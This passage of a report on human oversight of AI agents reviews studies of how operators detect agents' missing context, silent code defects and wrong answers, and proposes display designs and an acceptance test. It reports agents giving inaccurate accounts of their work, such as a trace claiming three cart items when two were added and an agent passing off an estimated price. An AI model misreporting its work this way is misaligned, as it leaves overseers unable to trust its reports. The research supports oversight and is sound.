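Participants noticed fewer than half as many gaps with the collapsed display as with the full one, mainly because they had become less ready to suspect a gap. Their ability to tell what the agent knew (d′) fell only slightly, while their criterion rose a great deal. If they had kept the criterion they used with the full display, they would have noticed about 28 of the 40 gaps even with the collapsed one, but would also have raised about 14 false alarms.

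Operators could therefore catch many of the gaps they miss if a developer made them more suspicious at the right moments, perhaps by warning that the agent may not have read whole files. Better discrimination would require information that distinguishes cases, such as which file the agent read only in part.

With the collapsed display, participants answered fewer questions correctly but were more confident, so their overconfidence rose from 2 to 17 points. If every answer had the mean confidence, the Brier score would rise from 0.17 to 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from giving 50 per cent confidence every time.

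### How many answers are enough

A hundred answers per display are enough to establish the change in the criterion but not the change in sensitivity. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in d′ would run from a fall of about 1.1 to a rise of about 0.6. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as small as the one in the table would require roughly 2,300 answers per display, for example from 115 people answering 20 questions with each display. Detecting the change in the criterion would require only about 45 answers per display. A small company with a dozen testers can therefore find out whether a new display makes people much less suspicious, but probably not whether it makes them slightly less perceptive.

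Real answers aren't independent, because answers from the same person or about the same session tend to be similar. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* notes that the usual model is equivalent to a probit regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The regression uses whether there was a gap, which display the participant used and the interaction between the two to predict whether she reports a gap. The interaction coefficient is the change in d′, here −0.26. A multilevel version can give each person and each session its own baseline, and can include variables that differ between questions, such as response time.

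### Silent defects in "Looks Fine to Me"

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far people's confidence can differ from their accuracy when they supervise a coding agent. In the experiment, 36 people each received six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't catch, and in the other two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

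One result is missing. Participants resolved 28 of the remaining 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is presumably time spent repairing the defect.

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of these they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to add up members' charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants' own tests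 or questions produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

The overall detection rate of 39 per cent could easily have been much higher or lower with defects other than the six tested. Participants caught 75 per cent of the billing defects but only 8 per cent of those in a task about overlapping class times, where the faulty code merged classes that ran back to back. Their average confidence was high in both tasks.

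Participants completed two rounds of three tasks and saw how their first-round solutions had performed before starting the second. They resolved 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, while their confidence barely changed. They checked about as often in both rounds, but more of their checks were relevant in the second. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

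Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful and that a single success undoes the effect, but the second group contained only six people. If they had caught one more defect, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would have risen from about 2 per cent to about 14. The two groups also faced partly different tasks. Overall, participants caught 39 per cent of silent defects before a visible failure and 40 per cent after one.

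Even if the effect is real, the catch rate alone can't show whether a failure made people better at spotting errors or only more suspicious. To tell the difference, a researcher would also need to know how often people suspected correct code.

The experiment varied how visible the defects were but gave everyone the same interface, so it doesn't show whether a different display would have helped. It also tested whether people noticed faulty code, which an agent can write even when it has every relevant fact in its context.

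### Activity, confidence and approvals

Clicks, ratings and approvals are poor evidence of oversight, but a company may be tempted to rely on them because it can record them without running an experiment.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, keystroke rate and cursor movement didn't distinguish the silent defects that people caught from those they missed, but time without typing did. People spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they caught a defect and 43 per cent when they missed one. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, so software that flagged inactive operators might well flag the most careful ones.

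Confidence stays high whether or not people are right. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing a person with herself. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. But participants who generally rated themselves higher were not reliably more thorough than those who rated themselves lower. An operator who feels she has checked less than usual may want to look again, but her manager can't use the ratings to rank her against her colleagues.

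Satisfaction and task completion don't show whether operators understand the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), coding agents improved people's accuracy on an initial web development task, and people preferred them to a chatbot that left the coding to the user. But agent users understood their code less well.

Approval rates depend mostly on what the agent requests. If 98 of its 100 requests are harmless, a perfect operator approves 98 per cent and one who never reads them approves 100 per cent. Zhu and Cai similarly call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A tester can learn more by planting some harmful requests in a project that contains nothing valuable. The operator's hit rate is the share of planted requests she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests she rejects.

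### Experienced operators

Skill at the task and experience with agents may have different effects. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agent tools made no measurable difference. Researchers should record both and not assume that people who use agents often are good at supervising them.

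Experience with a product can also distort a comparison of displays, because people carry over expectations, such as what a queued message will do. If all the participants already use one of the two displays at work, that display has an advantage. They should have time to get used to the other before the test, perhaps a week of ordinary work.

### Rare gaps

In the invented experiment, 40 per cent of the questions concerned gaps. This keeps the experiment short, but gaps are probably much rarer in ordinary work, and the difference affects some of the scores.

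If the agent lacked 20 of 1,000 facts and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, operators with the full display would notice 15 gaps and raise 196 false alarms, while those with the collapsed display would notice 7 and raise 49. Operators would then be right about 94 per cent of the facts with the collapsed display and 80 per cent with the full one. With a mean confidence of 88 per cent, users of the collapsed display would now be underconfident by about 6 points.

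The overconfidence of 17 points therefore depends on how many gaps the researcher put into the test. It is safer to report accuracy and confidence separately for gaps and for other facts. It is also safer to weight errors by the harm they cause, because a missed gap can lead to a deleted database, while an unnecessary check may waste a minute.

This calculation does not account for people probably also becoming less suspicious when gaps are rare. A researcher can measure this by giving each participant a long session with only one gap, which yields one useful answer per person. About 24 people per display would be enough if the two displays' true hit rates were 75 and 35 per cent, but about 390 would be needed if they were 50 and 40 per cent.

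### Several agents at once

An operator who supervises several agents has to remember which of them knows what. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people using an interface designed for parallel coding finished an average of 5.69 of six tickets, compared with 4.19 without it. They also expected to comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents in future. Neither result measures how much they knew about each agent.

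A researcher could replay three agents' sessions side by side, pause them together and ask the participant what one named agent knows, sometimes choosing an agent whose session the participant wasn't looking at. Some questions should be about which agent had seen a particular message, because the participant may correctly remember that one of them received it but name the wrong one. When the study compares two interfaces, both should show the same number of agents. Otherwise, people who run more agents because an interface makes it easy may seem less well informed only because they have more to follow.

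## How to choose a display and test whether it helps

A display that shows every step the agent took can make an important step hard to find, while a summary can omit it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, compared several displays in three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

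### Small errors in a long trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the existing interface, which lists each action with summaries and screenshots. One of nine pizza orders went wrong, as did five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the cart held only two items, but the trace listed three as added and the participant believed it.

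Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter designs. People judged whether finished answers were correct, with the full trace still available beside the summary.

| Design | What it shows | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps as linked boxes | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
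| Citation | A short written account with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart shows little besides that process. But an agent can follow a reasonable process, such as checking the aquarium's website, and still get the price wrong.

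For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts below.

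| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new interface didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Its small accuracy advantage came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they used the original trace. People found errors faster with the new interface, but they also became more confident about the errors they missed. With so few participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

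The green ticks may have contributed to the problem. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick. The operator then saw the same false claim twice, and the second time it looked as if someone had verified it.

### A trace that people read more accurately

A redesigned trace did much better in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026). Their tool, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram of recorded actions, including compactions and calls to subagents, and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real session. They used VibeTrace for five questions and the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on, for the other five.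 They answered 95 per cent correctly with VibeTrace and 76 per cent with the terminal, and took 44 seconds on average instead of 100.

The two studies set different tasks. Yan and colleagues asked people what the agent had done, where it had failed and why. The trace contained the evidence, and a red mark probably led people to some of it. The Magentic-UI participants had to decide whether an answer was true, and estimating a ticket price doesn't trigger an error.

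Another difference is that VibeTrace draws its diagram from recorded events, while the Magentic-UI checklist repeated the agent's claims. VibeTrace was also compared with a weaker baseline, since the original Magentic-UI trace already included summaries and linked screenshots. Yan and colleagues don't report confidence, so their participants may also have become surer of their wrong answers. A study of 12 people could easily miss a real gain in accuracy.

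A smaller experiment supports the idea that a better layout helps people find information. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about agents' work with a new interface and 80 per cent with an existing dashboard, although both contained the same categories of information.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell if an agent had done a task correctly. The 20 participants saw a chat with a progress checklist and the final output. In some sessions they also had a diagram of the completed steps, which they could open to inspect each input and output. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. The diagram gave people evidence that the chat lacked, and they succeeded mainly when they compared several sources. But every session contained an error, so someone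 who distrusted everything would have scored 100 per cent. The result therefore can't show whether the diagram made people better at telling good work from bad (d′) or only more suspicious.

A well-organised view of recorded events is a good choice for an operator who wants to know which file the agent read. If she wants to know whether the result is right, she also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's account.

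### Eight design choices

| Choice | Reason for | Reason against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery mark on each operator message | She can tell whether a correction could have affected an edit | Adds clutter when messages arrive within a second | In some products; no known experiment |
| Separate marks for "shown to you" and "seen by the agent" | Covers files and subagents' findings as well as messages | She may take "seen" to mean "understood" | Proposal |
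| Line where compaction happened | Separates what the agent has in full from what it has only in summary | She may think the agent has lost everything above the line | Some products show a notice; no known experiment |
| Age of each status | Exposes a frozen label | A slow command may look stuck | Proposal |
| File names in collapsed lines | Reveals a wrong turn within seconds | Long lists crowd a small screen | Users' reports |
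| Automatic expansion of risky steps | Directs attention to costly mistakes | She may ignore whatever stays closed | Indirect |
| Claims linked to log entries | Makes checking quicker | A link can look like proof | Tested together with other changes |
| Judging before reading the agent's account | Prevents the account from steering her | Slow and sometimes irritating | Mixed results on other tasks |

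One label can combine the two kinds of delivery mark. In the login example, the label on the operator's message would read "waiting" at 10:02:05 and "in the agent's context since 10:02:31". After a compaction, it would read "replaced by a summary". The harness can generate the label from the requests it sends, so the model doesn't have to write it. A subagent's finding needs a mark for each agent, because the operator and the subagent may have it while the lead does not.

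The line that marks a compaction should link to the summary, so that the operator can check whether a rule survived. VibeTrace marks compactions in its diagram, but Yan and colleagues tested the diagram as a whole, so their result doesn't show whether the marks helped. To keep a status up to date, the harness could confirm every ten seconds that a command is still running. The display could then distinguish a slow command from a lost connection.

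These marks take up little room and report recorded facts, so it seems reasonable to add them before running an experiment. The case for showing file names is similar, and the dispute over Claude Code 2.1.20 showed how much some developers relied on them.

#### Expansion by risk

Automatic expansion depends on a rule for deciding what is risky. *Vibe-GUIDE* cites an experiment in which highlighting code that a person was likely to need to edit made edits faster and better aimed. Highlighting code that the model had given a low probability didn't help. A display that expands whatever the model is unsure about might therefore expand the wrong steps.

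A fixed list is easier to test. It could include deletions, messages to other people, changes outside the project and failed tool calls. But it wouldn't have included the aquarium error, since estimating a price isn't dangerous. The display should also show what the agent looked for and couldn't find, as several Magentic-UI participants asked.

#### Links from claims to evidence

Links help only if following them is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A link meets that condition if it opens the result of one test rather than the top of a long log.

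Given the Magentic-UI result, it also seems wise to leave out the ticks, because a tick suggests that somebody has already checked the claim. With "Tests passed (log entry 41)", the operator can see where to check it. If software can't match a claim to any log entry, the display should mark it as unmatched.

#### Judging before reading

A display can ask the operator to commit to her own view before it shows the agent's. According to *AI Watchdog*, prompts that interrupt automatic acceptance in this way have reduced bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such prompts failed in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

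In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both and some did neither. Those who examined only the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. They accepted significantly fewer than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group that received no questions. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

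The participants had all read the draft before the questions appeared, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of forming a judgment before reading. An agent's operator could do this by answering a question such as "What must be true before you deploy this?" before opening the agent's closing message. If she answers that the refund tests must pass, the display would show the log entries for those tests above the agent's account. This takes time, so it makes sense only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

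### The case for terminals

De Masi (2026) argues in *Terminal Is All You Need* that many successful coding agents use a text terminal for good reasons. Language models and terminals both use text, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a picture of a screen. The conversation, proposed commands, approvals and history appear in one stream that the operator can read. She can also write in ordinary language, so she no longer has to memorise commands.

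The argument is strongest for approvals, where the operator can read the exact command that will run. It is weaker for the history, because a terminal can collapse file names or place a message before an edit that the model had already requested, just as a graphical window can. In VibeTrace's experiment, people read the terminal less accurately than the other display, so text may suit the agent better than it suits a person trying to find one step among hundreds.

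De Masi argues mainly from theory and calls for a controlled test. He suggests comparing a transparent text stream with an opaque replay of a graphical interface, but this would put the replay at a disadvantage. A fairer test would show the same events as a terminal stream and as a diagram. Meanwhile, a developer can use a diagram to find a step and the exact text to approve a command.

### Watching and delegating

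Better displays may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents are built around the agent's needs and push people out of the loop, and that long use erodes the skills that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired operator approves whatever reads smoothly, a developer treats her approvals as a sign of quality, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. They argue that no interface can fully prevent fatigue, so organisations also need breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

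This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on declining skills comes from self-reports and a study of essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it, because no display can help someone who has stopped reading it.

People delegate work so that they don't have to watch it. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and watching often felt like wasted time. In their later experiment, the side panel of agent decisions cut the share of waiting time that people spent on other browser tabs from 35 to 13 per cent. Six of the 16 participants caught unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, but the median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. An operator who wants to do other things while the agent works might reasonably decide that the panel isn't worth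 the extra effort.

Watching closely isn't a complete safeguard. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a web agent on pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Supervision helped avoid more of these designs, but it also narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load.

Many experienced users want something in between. In the *Hedwig* (2026) survey, 11 of 21 respondents preferred to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison in which the method of oversight had more effect on how often people encountered an agent's problematic actions than on how well they corrected them. That is a reason to block an irreversible action until the operator approves it, rather than rely on her to be watching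 when it happens.

A test can also measure how much human attention an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed a human to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A good display should likewise reduce how much an operator has to check to reach the same reliability. The test should also include people who have been away and need to catch up.

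### An acceptance test

The test uses the replays described earlier, with faults planted in advance and limits that the developer sets before seeing any results.

1. Record about ten sessions in which the faults really occur. Hold a message until the turn ends, trigger a compaction that drops a rule, make a search time out, and have a subagent leave out a finding. Editing the screen afterwards could leave clues.
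2. Record similar sessions without these faults, to measure false alarms.
3. Recruit 24 people who supervise agents at work and had no part in the design. Have them watch half the sessions, and do another task during the rest before returning to the screen.
4. With each display, ask every participant ten questions about facts the agent lacked and ten about facts it had. Record their confidence each time.
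5. Compare the results with the limits, and then sort the missed gaps by type of fault.

The limits and results below are invented.

| Measure | Limit | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps missed | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| False alarms | 15% | 8% | 10% |
| Overconfidence on questions about gaps | 10 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Median time to catch up after an absence | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

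The new display fails the test because it leaves people overconfident, although it is faster and they miss fewer gaps with it. They judge 75 per cent of the gaps correctly but are 91 per cent confident, and an operator that confident is unlikely to look again. If 35 of the 60 missed gaps involve compaction, the developer can make the compaction line easier to notice and repeat the test.

A company whose agents can delete customers' data should choose a stricter limit than one whose agents draft internal notes. Participants missed 46 per cent of wrong answers with each of the two Magentic-UI displays, and failed to spot the error in 35 per cent of sessions with Wu and colleagues' diagram. Those tasks were different, but the results suggest that a limit of 20 per cent would be hard to meet.

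A result just under the limit could be luck. With 240 independent answers about gaps, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate was below 20 per cent only if people missed 37 or fewer. If answers from the same person have a modest correlation of 0.1, the maximum falls to about 32.

The developer should retest after every release of the interface, but needn't recruit 24 people each time. A script can send messages containing random codes, press Stop during a slow command, make a search fail and cut the network connection, then compare the marks on the screen with the captured requests. It can also save the default screen and compare it with the previous version's. Release notes can leave such changes out, so they aren't a safe substitute for these tests.

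If a change to the default screen affects what operators can see, the display should be tested again. The new test should use different faults and, preferably, people who haven't taken the test before, because practice could make a worse display look better.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' ordinary output between releases to see whether operators catch them. This would reveal fatigue that a one-hour test can't, but it is also workplace surveillance. A company that tries it should tell its operators, make sure planted errors can't reach customers even if missed, and give anyone who misses several in a row a break or a different task.
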